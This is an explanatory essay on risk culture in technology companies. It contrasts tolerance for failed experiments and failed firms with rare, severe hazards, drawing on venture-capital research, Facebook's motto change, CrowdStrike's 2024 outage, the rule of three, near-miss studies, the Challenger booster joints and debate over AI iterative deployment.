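# Risk culture in technology companies: tolerance for failure, replaceable firms and safety decisions

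## What do tolerance for failure and replaceable firms have to do with safety?

When a company that makes a phone app fails, its investors lose their money, its staff look for other jobs and its customers download a different app. A serious nuclear reactor failure harms people across a whole region, including those who never bought electricity from it. After Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986, the authorities evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat, which is still empty forty years later.

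Technology companies formed their habits making products like apps. They release a product early, see what breaks and repair it, and their founders and investors accept bankruptcy as a normal risk of trying something new. Some of these companies now make products that could fail more like a reactor than an app, such as driverless cars, medical devices and the most capable AI models. Researchers who study risk culture in technology companies ask how the old habits affect decisions about accidents that are unlikely but severe and that mostly harm people outside the company.

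### What regulators mean by risk culture and safety culture

Risk culture is the set of shared habits and incentives that determine which risks people in an organisation notice, report, accept or refuse. A company's rules may require an engineer to stop a launch when a test fails, but whether she does depends a good deal on what happened to the last engineer who stopped one.

The Basel Committee, in which national bank supervisors agree common standards, defines risk culture in its guidance *Corporate governance* (2026) as a bank's "norms, attitudes and behaviours related to risk awareness, risk-taking and risk management", along with the controls that shape decisions. Every bank has a risk culture in this sense, whether its traders are timid or reckless. The Committee also defines risk appetite, the amount and type of risk that a bank decides in advance to take, and risk capacity, the most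 it could take given its capital, its controls and the rules it works under. Both terms relate risk mainly to the bank's own resources. Elsewhere in the guidance, the Committee also considers outsiders. It ranks depositors' interests above shareholders', especially at retail banks, and warns that weak governance at an important bank can spread trouble through the wider economy.

Safety culture is a narrower idea than risk culture. It is a risk culture in which safety takes priority over output when the two conflict. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the review of the Chernobyl accident, but left its meaning open. The same group's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear plant safety issues "as an overriding priority" the attention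 "warranted by their significance". The group also wrote that the safety policy of a company that runs a reactor should put safety above production targets and project schedules whenever they conflict. In a later leaflet, the IAEA gives what it describes as its traditional definition, which is nearly the same but refers to "protection and safety issues" instead of nuclear plant safety issues.

The *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that follow from a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals", so as to protect people and the environment. The NRC explained that policy statements are not regulations and that it cannot enforce them against the companies it licenses.

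The banking and nuclear definitions set different standards. Under the Basel Committee's definition, a trading firm could have an excellent risk culture however bold its bets, as long as it understood them, held capital against them and stayed within its limits. A reactor operator that traded safety against output in the same way would not have a safety culture under the nuclear definition.

The NRC says that its reviews of incidents at power plants, fuel facilities, and medical and industrial sites found that weak safety culture was an underlying cause or made the incident worse. The problems it lists are pressure to keep producing, poor oversight of changes, poor communication and a lack of questioning. At one nuclear plant, security officers slept in a "ready room" during their shift. This evidence only suggests that culture contributes to accidents, because the reviewers started from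 cases where something had already gone wrong. An investigator who looks for a weak culture after an incident will often find one, and the reviews did not count sites with equally weak cultures and no incident.

An organisation's description of itself is an even poorer guide. The IAEA's advisory group expected organisations that read its account of safety culture to reply that they already worked that way, so it told them to look for tangible signs and supplied a long set of questions they could use to examine themselves. The group thought good practices were not enough if staff followed them mechanically.

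Tolerance for failure is the norm that failing honestly, without fraud, does little harm to the reputations of founders, staff and investors and may count as experience. A founder whose first company closed can raise money for a second, and some investors will prefer her to a first-time founder.

A rare, severe risk is one that is unlikely to cause harm in any one year or release, but whose harm would be very large or irreversible. Take two hypothetical factories. One loses $1 million every year to small breakdowns, and the other has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion accident. The average yearly cost is $1 million at both. But the first manager sees that cost in the accounts every year, while the second could work there for forty years and have about a 96 per cent chance of never seeing an accident.

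### Three different events called failure

People in technology say that failure is acceptable, even useful. This sounds wise or alarming depending on which failure the listener has in mind.

An experiment fails when it does not give the result its designers hoped for. For example, a shopping site shows a new checkout page to one visitor in a hundred, those visitors buy less, and the team takes the page down the same afternoon. The team has lost a little revenue and learned something about its customers.

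A firm fails when it runs out of money and closes or sells what is left of the business. Investors lose their stake and employees lose their jobs, but the engineers, the customers and often the product move to other companies.

A hazardous system fails when its operators lose control of something that can injure people or do damage on a large scale, such as a reactor core, a loaded aircraft or a tank of toxic gas.

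Any of these can happen without the others. A company can go bankrupt while running a safe plant, and a large company can survive an accident that kills people. These can also happen together. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the reactor's cooling pumps. If the turbine had only supplied too little power, the test would have failed harmlessly and the engineers would have tried again. But they were running the test on a working reactor, so it could also cause an accident.

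The case for tolerating failed experiments and failed firms rests on consent, a capped loss and another chance, so it does not extend to failures of hazardous systems where those are missing. The shopping site's team capped its loss by deciding in advance how many visitors would see the new page. Investors in a start-up chose the gamble, stand to gain if it pays off, and know that the most they can lose is what they put in. When the start-up closes, its people can try something else. Someone who lives downwind of a chemical plant has usually not chosen the risk and gets no share of the profits, and nobody can promise her a limit on the damage.

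Being strict about accidents also doesn't require being harsh toward people who make mistakes. Since 1996 the NRC has expected employers to let staff raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, and the Basel Committee asks bank boards to protect employees who report problems. An engineer who expects punishment for a small error has a reason to hide it, and if she does, her colleagues lose the chance to correct it before it combines with something worse. So a reactor operator may well want some of the technology industry's forgiveness for people who admit errors, though it cannot take the same relaxed attitude to a meltdown.

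Banks fit this division less neatly. A small bank can fail like any other firm, but the failure of a very large one can halt payments and lending for people who never dealt with it, which makes the firm itself the hazardous system. The same could become true of a technology company once hospitals, power grids or governments depend on its service from hour to hour, even if the service was unimportant when it began.

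### Two senses of "replaceable"

If a food-delivery company closes on Monday, its riders and restaurants can sign up with a competitor by the end of the week, and people can still order meals. A firm is replaceable in this sense if its customers, staff and function pass quickly to other firms when it fails. This kind of replaceability is good for a market economy. The failure of a replaceable firm does society little harm, which is a large part of why society can let so many people start companies.

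Now suppose the food-delivery company is healthy but refuses to promise delivery in ten minutes, because its riders would have to run red lights. If its customers leave for a competitor that makes the promise, a less cautious firm replaces a cautious one, and the streets are no safer because the competitor's riders run the red lights. This is the reasoning behind the "someone else will" argument, that holding back is pointless because a rival would do the same thing, perhaps less safely.

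The claim that other firms can serve a company's customers is separate from the claim that less cautious firms will replace it. The second depends on whether anyone can stop those firms. When a nuclear reactor closes for repairs, other power stations can often supply its customers. But its owner need not fear that a rival will run a reactor with the same fault unrepaired, so long as a regulator forbids it.

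*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that many researchers consider advanced AI high-risk and yet subject to less oversight than other high-risk sectors. It also reports that researchers prefer international agreements to national rules partly because, without cooperation, competition could lead states to neglect safety. Governments would then face the same red-light problem as firms, but with no regulator above them.

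The argument that dangerous rivals are a reason to build AI can be a serious one, and people who make it do not always think it settles how carefully to build. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

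A manager may worry less about a risk if she believes that others can replace her firm and that a rival would take the risk anyway. Her firm's collapse would then seem no great loss, and her restraint would seem to achieve nothing. But both beliefs concern the firm and its market position, not the damage it may do to others. If a company poisons a well and then fails, a competitor can take over its customers in a week, but the water will still be undrinkable.

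### Who bears the loss, and whether anyone can undo it

An external loss is the part of a loss borne by people outside the firm that took the risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a start-up stores batteries beside a town and a fire does $300 million of damage to the town. The start-up has $20 million in cash and no insurance. It pays the town all $20 million, leaving an external loss of $280 million. Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they invested, stops the town from collecting the rest from the shareholders.

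A loss is irreversible when no later effort or payment can restore what was lost. A photo-storage company that charges its customers twice by mistake can refund them. But if it accidentally publishes their private photographs, it cannot retrieve the copies strangers have already made, even if it deletes the originals and pays compensation.

The size of a loss, whether it can be reversed, and who bears it are separate questions. A stock market crash can destroy a fortune that later growth restores, while a single death is permanent but small by the standards of disasters. An investor can lose an entire investment without the loss falling on outsiders. Critics of technology companies worry about losses that are very large, irreversible, and borne by outsiders.

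### The thesis and its rival

This section examines the thesis that technology companies apply habits suited to small, recoverable losses to work where the losses are large and irreversible. The thesis is about behaviour, so it can hold even if no executive believes that a meltdown is as acceptable as a failed checkout page. An executive may have spent fifteen years in companies that rewarded her for releasing early and repairing later, where the repair always worked, and may now make decisions about a more dangerous product at the same pace and with the same instincts. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, makes this case about his former employer. He said in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that releasing AI systems and improving them in use worked well for chatbots, but that systems that act in the world need far more rigour.

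The thesis could be wrong in at least two ways. Companies might change their habits when they enter a dangerous field, because they hire people from that field or because regulators and insurers make them. Or they might keep their habits without doing any harm. Establishing the thesis would require showing that the habits persist and that they make severe accidents more likely than some available alternative would.

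The rival view is that fast learning makes technology safer. Nobody can foresee every way a new machine will go wrong, and a company that waits until it has thought of everything will mostly prepare for the wrong problems, whereas real use reveals the ones that actually occur. On this view, quick release followed by quick repair is a safety method, and delay harms people whom a better product would have protected in the meantime.

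OpenAI has made this argument about AI in a statement that the commentator thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to picture the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most kinds of work, as one sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing ability. If that were so, developers could only rehearse for the jump, and they would treat each current system with more caution than its abilities seemed to deserve. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it held back for fear of malicious use. It now sees AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It therefore adopted iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and improving the safeguards as problems appear in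 use.

A critic of OpenAI can accept that people learn from failures, and OpenAI's argument does not depend on accepting catastrophes. The two sides disagree about whether minor failures will come before catastrophic ones. OpenAI's reasoning works if dangerous faults tend to appear first in weaker systems, causing minor incidents that people notice and understand in time to fix the stronger systems. If a fault can stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to do irreversible harm, people could first learn of it from the harm they needed to prevent.

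## Why do technology companies accept failure, and what do they gain by it?

Young technology companies get much of their money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in start-ups and hope to sell them for far more some years later. A fund like this can lose money on most of its companies and still do well. Take an invented fund that puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups:

| What each start-up returns | Number of start-ups | Invested | Returned |
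|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | $60 million | $0 |
| The money invested | 7 | $35 million | $35 million |
| 40 times the money invested | 1 | $5 million | $200 million |
| Whole fund | 20 | $100 million | $235 million |

The fund more than doubles its money, and all of the profit comes from one company. If the partners had rescued all twelve failures, so that each paid back its $5 million, the fund would have gained $60 million. If they had turned down the one winner and kept the $5 million, the fund would have ended up with $195 million less. The partners therefore have good reason to back strange ideas and little reason to blame a founder whose company closes, since she did roughly what they funded her to do.

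Actual returns have a similar pattern. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examines US start-ups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. Investors lost money on about 55 per cent of them. The 6 per cent that returned more than five times the investment brought in about half of everything investors got back. The researchers had to estimate many of the returns because their data lacked sale prices for many start-ups, but they say the results hold under a wide range of estimates.

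Experienced investors also find it hard to pick winners in advance. Kerr and colleagues obtained the private records of one successful venture firm, whose partners had scored each start-up when they first invested in it. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The partners may be better judges than this correlation implies, since it leaves out every start-up they turned down. But among the companies they backed, they could barely tell the future successes from the rest, so they had to back many and expect most to disappoint.

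The table above leaves out losses to outsiders. Suppose one of the twelve failures was the battery company from the earlier example, whose fire left a town with $280 million of damage that nobody paid for. Because of limited liability, the company's entry in the table would still be zero. The partners would still report a profit of $135 million, less than half of what the town lost. A lawsuit would worry them more if the fire had happened at their one successful company, because that company could pay damages.

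The table also leaves out benefits to outsiders. If the winner makes a search engine that saves millions of people an hour a week, most of that benefit goes to people who never bought a share. So an investor's accounts can make a fund look better or worse for society than it is.

### Paying to find out

Investors also accept failure because a test can be worth paying for even if it fails. Kerr and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical project that costs $110 to bring to market and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000, but is otherwise worth nothing. On average it is worth $100, so nobody should pay $110 for it.

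An investor could first run a test that comes out well one time in ten. After a good result, the project has a 10 per cent chance of working, which makes it worth $1,000 on average, or $890 more than it costs. Since only one test in ten gives a good result, the chance to run the test is worth a tenth of $890, or $89. Paying $50 for it is therefore sensible, even though the investor will usually get a bad result and close the project. Without the test, nobody would try the project.

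Venture investors apply this reasoning by funding start-ups in rounds. A start-up might first get enough money to show that its technology works, then enough to find out whether anyone will buy it. If the evidence from one round is poor, the investors don't fund the next. Kerr and colleagues report that some of the best venture firms have among the highest rates of abandoning start-ups, partly because they are good at designing tests and acting on the results.

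The method works best where tests are cheap, and software tests became very cheap. Industry observers described internet companies that founders could start for under $50,000, using free software and rented computers, when the same companies would have cost $5 million a decade earlier. A founder could put up a website with a tenth of the features she eventually wanted and see whether anyone used it.

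Renewable energy was much harder to test this way, because a company often had to build a large plant to find out whether its technology worked at a reasonable cost. Venture investors briefly put a lot of money into biofuels and solar power, did badly, and mostly moved to energy software and other products that were cheaper to try. In 2010, information technology companies received 51 per cent of US venture money. So the industry's good experience with failure comes largely from fields that investors chose because failures there cost them little.

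Cheap tests can sometimes make dangerous work safer too. Kerr and colleagues describe TerraPower, a start-up with a new design for a nuclear reactor. Testing the design would once have required building a real plant for several billion dollars, but the company's engineers could use supercomputers to simulate the inside of the reactor and change the design repeatedly, without injuring anyone if a simulated reactor melted down. The simulation can only reveal faults that its physics covers, so the first real reactor would still require care even after a good result.

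### Why Silicon Valley forgave failed founders

A fund that invests in many companies can survive the failure of some, but founders and engineers have only one career each, so they need some assurance that a failed company will not ruin their careers.

AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies at the University of California, Berkeley, compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, a belt of technology companies around Boston. Her book *Regional Advantage* draws on more than a hundred interviews. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), she found that people in Silicon Valley revered entrepreneurs, changed jobs often and attached no stigma to failure, while companies on Route 128 were more rigid.

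Saxenian's later article, *Inside-Out* (1996), traced the difference to how Silicon Valley and Route 128 organised work. Silicon Valley engineers moved easily between companies and discussed their work with competitors and suppliers. The large companies on Route 128 did most things in-house, kept secrets and expected loyalty. An engineer whose company closed in Silicon Valley could take her skills and contacts to another company nearby, so the closure did her less harm. Saxenian thought the region was resilient because it did not depend on the success of any one company.

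Silicon Valley and Route 128 had roughly the same number of technology jobs in 1975. By 1990 Silicon Valley had added about 150,000, three times as many as Route 128. Saxenian argued that differences in wages, land prices, taxes and military spending could not explain the gap.

Her comparison is good evidence that a region can thrive while its companies come and go, but weaker evidence that forgiving failure caused the growth, because the two regions differed in many other ways. In one of her main examples, openness seems to explain the outcome better than tolerance for failure does. Apollo, a Route 128 company, pioneered the engineering workstation, a powerful desktop computer, in 1980, but its machines were incompatible with other companies' machines. Sun, which started in Silicon Valley two years later, used an existing operating system and published its specifications. Sun overtook Apollo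 in 1987, and Hewlett-Packard bought Apollo in 1989.

### Does tolerating failure lead to more innovation?

Economists have tried to isolate tolerance for failure from the other features of places like Silicon Valley. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) does this with a mathematical model of a worker and an employer over two periods. In each period, the worker can shirk, use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or try a new method that will probably do worse at first but may turn out better.

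Here is a simple version with invented numbers. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40 per cent chance of being one that always works and a 60 per cent chance of being one that never does. A worker who uses the familiar method once a year for two years can expect one success on average. Suppose she instead tries the new method first, keeps it if it works and goes back to the familiar one if it doesn't. She can expect 0.4 successes in the first year and 0.7 in the second, for a total of 1.1.

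So the employer should want her to experiment, even though it raises her chance of failing in the first year from 50 to 60 per cent. A bonus for first-year success would discourage her from experimenting, because the familiar method is more likely to earn it. The employer could encourage her by instead paying a bonus for success in both years, which she has a 40 per cent chance of earning with the new method and a 25 per cent chance with the familiar one.

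In Manso's full model, the cheapest contract that gets a worker to experiment pays her nothing for early success, may even pay her for early failure, and rewards later success. Oddly, someone who succeeds and then fails can earn less than someone who fails twice. This can make sense, as in the invented example, where a worker who succeeds with the new method and sticks with it never fails. An employer who sees a success followed by a failure therefore knows that she did something else. Without the reward for later success, she could collect the payment for failure by doing nothing.

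Manso describes how Bank of America tried something like this. The bank set aside 25 branches for trying out new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30 per cent. In the first year only 10 per cent of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often. Top executives considered raising the target to 40 per cent to convince the team that they meant it.

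The same reasoning applies to bankruptcy law. If the law lets a failed entrepreneur keep some of her property and start again without her old debts, she has more reason to try something new. Manso also argues for leniency on grounds beyond investors' interests. Other people copy and learn from successful inventions, so inventors receive only part of the value they create and will experiment less than would be best for society.

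Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, looked for the effect in real venture-backed companies that later went public. They measured each venture firm's tolerance by its willingness to keep investing in start-ups that were doing badly. Companies with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, as judged by their patents, and the link was strongest for ventures at high risk of failing. Tian and Wang also tested whether tolerant investors had simply picked more inventive start-ups, and concluded that this did not explain the result. But their sample includes only companies that survived long enough to go public, so it can't show how much tolerant investors lost on those that didn't.

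This can be consistent with the finding that some of the best venture firms are quick to abandon weak start-ups, partly because patents and profits are different goals, and patience may produce more of one than the other. A company can also close a project quickly and still forgive the people who worked on it. Kerr and colleagues think organisations need both abilities, and cite research finding that organisations that cannot stop failing projects choose less experimental ones to begin with. A company that runs dangerous equipment would also benefit from being able to stop a project on bad news, but venture investors practise stopping when the bad news is about profit.

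Kerr and colleagues also followed start-ups that received venture money between 1986 and 1997 and compared them with similar new companies that did not. By 2007, 75 per cent of the venture-backed companies had shut down, against 66 per cent of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.64 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the comparison group employed two-thirds as many as their whole group had. A group of companies can therefore create a lot of jobs even when most of them fail. This doesn't prove that the venture investors' methods caused the growth, because they may have picked companies that would have grown anyway.

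Together, these studies give decent support for tolerating failed experiments and failed firms when the goal is innovation, but they don't show whether tolerant companies have more or fewer accidents than strict ones, because none of them measures accidents. Tian and Wang study patents, and Kerr and colleagues study investment returns, closures and jobs. In Manso's model, a failure is a poor result for an employer who chose to take the chance, and it harms nobody else.

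### "Move fast and break things"

Facebook made tolerance for failure a rule for everyday programming. Fortune (2012) found posters all over its campus that read "Done is better than perfect" and "Move fast. Break things." Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, explained the second slogan in a letter to investors in Facebook's February 2012 IPO filing (*Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO*, 2012). He thought most companies slow down too much as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities, and he wrote that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough" (quoted in TechRadar, *10 things Zuckerberg's letter teaches us about Facebook*).

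Tolerating failure worked well for Facebook when it was small. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over*, the company got ahead of larger ones such as MySpace and Google by releasing updates quickly and accepting a few bugs. Such bugs did little harm, since a user who found a broken button could try again the next day.

In April 2014, Zuckerberg told a conference of software developers that Facebook had changed its motto to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", as Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Facebook Doesn't 'Move Fast And Break Things' Anymore* reported. He said the company changed it because fixing the bugs "was slowing us down", according to the Associated Press.

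By then, many other companies had built their own products on Facebook's. Their apps sent requests to Facebook through an API, a set of commands that one program uses to get data or services from another. In *f8*, a post on Facebook's blog for developers, Sukhar (2014) reported almost half a trillion requests a day, many of them from Facebook's own apps. At that volume, a bug that spoiled one request in a thousand would spoil nearly 500 million a day. Sukhar announced that Facebook would keep its core products for developers stable for two years at a time. It would also give its API numbered versions, so that apps relying on an older version could keep working when the newest one changed.

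Facebook's change of motto suggests that technology companies can give up old habits. Facebook gave up part of this one once it was causing problems for its own engineers and for outside developers whose business it wanted. A company has less reason to change when its mistakes hurt people who are neither its customers nor its partners, unless a court or a regulator gives it one.

### How engineers keep failures small

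Engineers have ways to limit the damage when something breaks, though slogans about breaking things leave them out. If a service has 10 million users and an update contains a hidden fault that locks out one user in fifty, sending the update to everyone at once would lock out 200,000 people. In a staged release, the engineers send it to 1 per cent of users first, so the fault would lock out about 2,000. They would see the failed log-ins on their monitors and roll the update back, returning those users to the previous version. OpenAI's iterative deployment applies a similar idea to AI models.

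Because engineers can roll back an update, they can reasonably release it before anyone is certain that it works. They need only be confident that they will notice a fault soon and that the old version will still run. Careful teams practise rollbacks and keep the old version compatible with any new data.

Google uses error budgets to decide how much unreliability to accept. If a team promises that its service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can be down for about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days. Those 43 minutes are the team's error budget. The team can use them on risky updates or lose them to faulty equipment, but once they run out, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

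A team could promise 99.99 per cent instead, which would leave it only about four minutes of downtime a month. But each further step tends to cost more, and someone with a patchy phone connection may never notice the difference. The budget also helps when the people who write new features want to release them and the people who keep the service running would rather nothing changed. The two groups agree on the budget before a dispute arises, then use it to decide what to do when they disagree, much as a bank uses its risk appetite.

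An error budget is much stricter than "move fast and break things", because it can force a team to stop releasing features that customers want. However, it puts reliability ahead of output only after the team has used up its allowance for failure.

After an outage, many technology companies hold a blameless review. Suppose an engineer deletes live customer records, thinking they are test records. The reviewers assume that she acted sensibly on what she knew. They ask why the test system looked just like the live one, which firing her would not change, and why one person could delete so much without a second person's approval. They then write a minute-by-minute account of what happened and assign each repair to a named person with a deadline.

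These disciplined methods suit faults that appear quickly and that engineers can undo, but they have limits with other faults. Rolling back a program doesn't recall the emails it sent or restore data it overwrote, unless someone kept a copy. An error budget based on downtime treats one 43-minute outage as equal to 43 one-minute outages. That is roughly right for a photo site, but the long outage could be far worse for a hospital that can't open its drug records. A downtime budget also doesn't count a leak of users' private messages if the service keeps answering every request.

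Engineers can set budgets for other faults, such as slow or wrong answers, but someone has to decide how much of each fault is acceptable in a month. A team can do that for failed log-ins, but there is no sensible monthly allowance for a fault that could kill thousands of people the first time it occurs.

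## When does learning from failure stop working?

A team can use trial and error to keep its service safe by sending an update to 1 per cent of its users, watching for failed log-ins and rolling back when they appear. This works because four conditions hold. The loss is bounded because a fault can reach only that 1 per cent. Feedback is prompt because the monitors show the fault within minutes. The step is reversible because the old version still runs. Failures are independent because a fault in the first group doesn't bring down the service for everyone else.

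Suppose a water company tests a new pipe coating in ten houses. If the coating flakes, the water turns brown within a day, the households complain, and the company replaces ten pipes. But if the coating releases a chemical that causes cancer fifteen years later, the water looks clean, so after a good first year the company coats every pipe in the city. By the time doctors notice the first cases, everyone has been drinking the water for years, and new pipes won't cure the people who are already ill. The small trial was supposed to limit the loss to ten households, but feedback was so slow that the company expanded the trial before the harm appeared.

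Independence is easier to overlook. Suppose the company has 1,000 pumps, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the pumps fail for unrelated reasons, about one fails each day, and the repair crew soon learns a lot about broken pumps. If instead all 1,000 pumps run the same software, and each day there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it stops every pump, the company will have about the same number of pump failures over many years. But it will typically wait a couple of years for the first failure, which will cut off the whole city's water at once.

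### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs deep inside Windows so that it can spot and block attacks. The company released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to other customers, who could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the release of the small files it sent out to help Falcon recognize new kinds of attack.

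At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that crashed Windows on the machines that loaded it. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected about 8.5 million devices by then. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, that was under 1 per cent of Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a counting error. The definition for this kind of file listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. In earlier files the 21st entry was a wildcard, which accepts any value, so Falcon never checked the 21st input. One of the new entries in July required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read the missing input, read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

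CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for thinking the file was safe: a stress test in March, the company's trust in an automatic checker, and the success of four earlier releases. None of these could have revealed the fault, because the tests and earlier releases had used the wildcard, and the checker assumed that Falcon would supply 21 inputs.

The machines all received the same fault and the safeguards all missed it for related reasons, so neither the machines nor the safeguards failed independently. CrowdStrike got feedback quickly, but only after millions of machines had the file. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet loaded it, but others were already crashing and restarting repeatedly. By 29 July about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

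CrowdStrike later added the missing checks and began staging these files too. If it had first sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Staging would have restored the limit on the loss even though nobody had found the counting error.

### What a clean record proves

CrowdStrike's four earlier releases were too few to establish much, even if they had tested the right thing. Showing that an accident is rare requires a long run of successes.

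If every release has the same chance, p, of causing an accident, regardless of what happened before, the chance of n clean releases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a value of p as implausible if it would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time, so the highest plausible value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate the rule of three.

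After 1,000 clean releases, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent per release. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But if it were 0.3 per cent, the next 1,000 releases would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one accident. To show by counting alone that the risk is below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million clean releases.

Small risks also accumulate. A company that takes a 0.1 per cent risk of an accident 500 times has a 39 per cent chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If ten companies each do this independently, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one of them has an accident, but on average six will have none. The managers of those six may well credit their own good judgment, though they took the same risks as the companies that had accidents.

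Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, averaging 25 miles an hour day and night, about twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

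Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. A company can collect miles faster by putting thousands of cars on public roads, but that makes pedestrians and other drivers part of the trial. It can also count injuries, which are about seventy times as common as deaths, so its 100 cars could show that they match the human injury rate by driving for about two months without an injury. Injury counts are useful evidence about deaths if the same faults cause both, but they would reveal little about a fault that rarely harms anyone and is fatal when it does.

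All of these figures assume that each trial resembles the next. A software company changes its product with every release, so its clean record doesn't cover a fault introduced yesterday. The figures also leave out anything engineers know besides the trial count. An engineer who correctly understands why a part can't overheat doesn't need 3 million trials to trust it.

### Why near misses reassure people

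A company that runs a rare, severe risk will usually have no accidents to study, but it may have near misses, which are events that could have become accidents. Near misses should be ideal feedback, because they happen more often than accidents and kill no one.

Take a rocket whose engineers can't tell whether its joints are sound or weak, and think the two equally likely. With invented numbers, a rocket with sound joints explodes on 1 per cent of flights and returns with burned seals on 5 per cent. A rocket with weak joints explodes on 20 per cent and returns with burned seals on 60 per cent. All other flights return with clean seals. After one safe flight, the engineers' estimate of the danger should depend on what they looked at:

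| What the engineers know | Chance of an explosion on the next flight |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10.5% |
| The rocket returned with clean seals | 4.3% |
| The rocket returned, but nobody checked the seals | 9.5% |
| The rocket returned with burned seals | 18.5% |

When a rocket comes back with burned seals, the engineers should become more worried, but if they record the flight simply as a success, they will become slightly less worried.

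Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to treat near misses as successes. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure partly by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both quite differently from the manager whose mission failed. A manager who hears only praise after a lucky escape has little reason to change her approach.

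Dillon and Tinsley then asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who had been told about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who had not. Their analysis suggests that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Taking more risk could have been sensible if they had lowered that estimate, since surviving a hazard can be evidence that it is less dangerous than it seemed. A manager who feels safer in this way could report the same risk as last year and still be more willing to launch.

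How a near miss affects people's judgment of risk depends on what they notice. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. They found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* describes how the researchers distinguish a "resilient" near miss, in which people believe that good work prevented the accident, from a "vulnerable" one, in which they see that only luck did. People can see the same event either way. For example, a homeowner whose house survives a hurricane may conclude that the house is sturdy, but she may buy more insurance if she finds a fallen tree a metre from her bedroom.

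Most of this evidence comes from people reading about imaginary decisions, and the results are mixed. In an insurance experiment published in 2019, Heinrich, Seifert and Then found that near-losses had no effect on how individuals evaluated the risk. They also cite older field data in which people who escaped flood damage by luck let their insurance lapse. Companies usually decide on launches in groups, and on PreventionWeb Dillon describes group decisions as a logical next step for research. If one engineer remembers a lucky escape and another remembers a well-handled problem, it isn't clear which memory will influence the group's decision more.

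### How NASA came to accept the fault that destroyed Challenger

Two solid rocket boosters helped launch the Space Shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments to keep the burning gas inside. If gas escaped, it could burn through the booster or the fuel tank beside it.

In 1977, four years before the first shuttle flight, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center studied tests in which pressure opened a gap at the seals in the booster joints. Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected pressure to close the gap. The engineers asked for a new design, and NASA turned them down. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that managers at NASA and Thiokol were slow to recognize that the joint was faulty,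 did not fix it once they knew, and eventually treated it as an acceptable flight risk.

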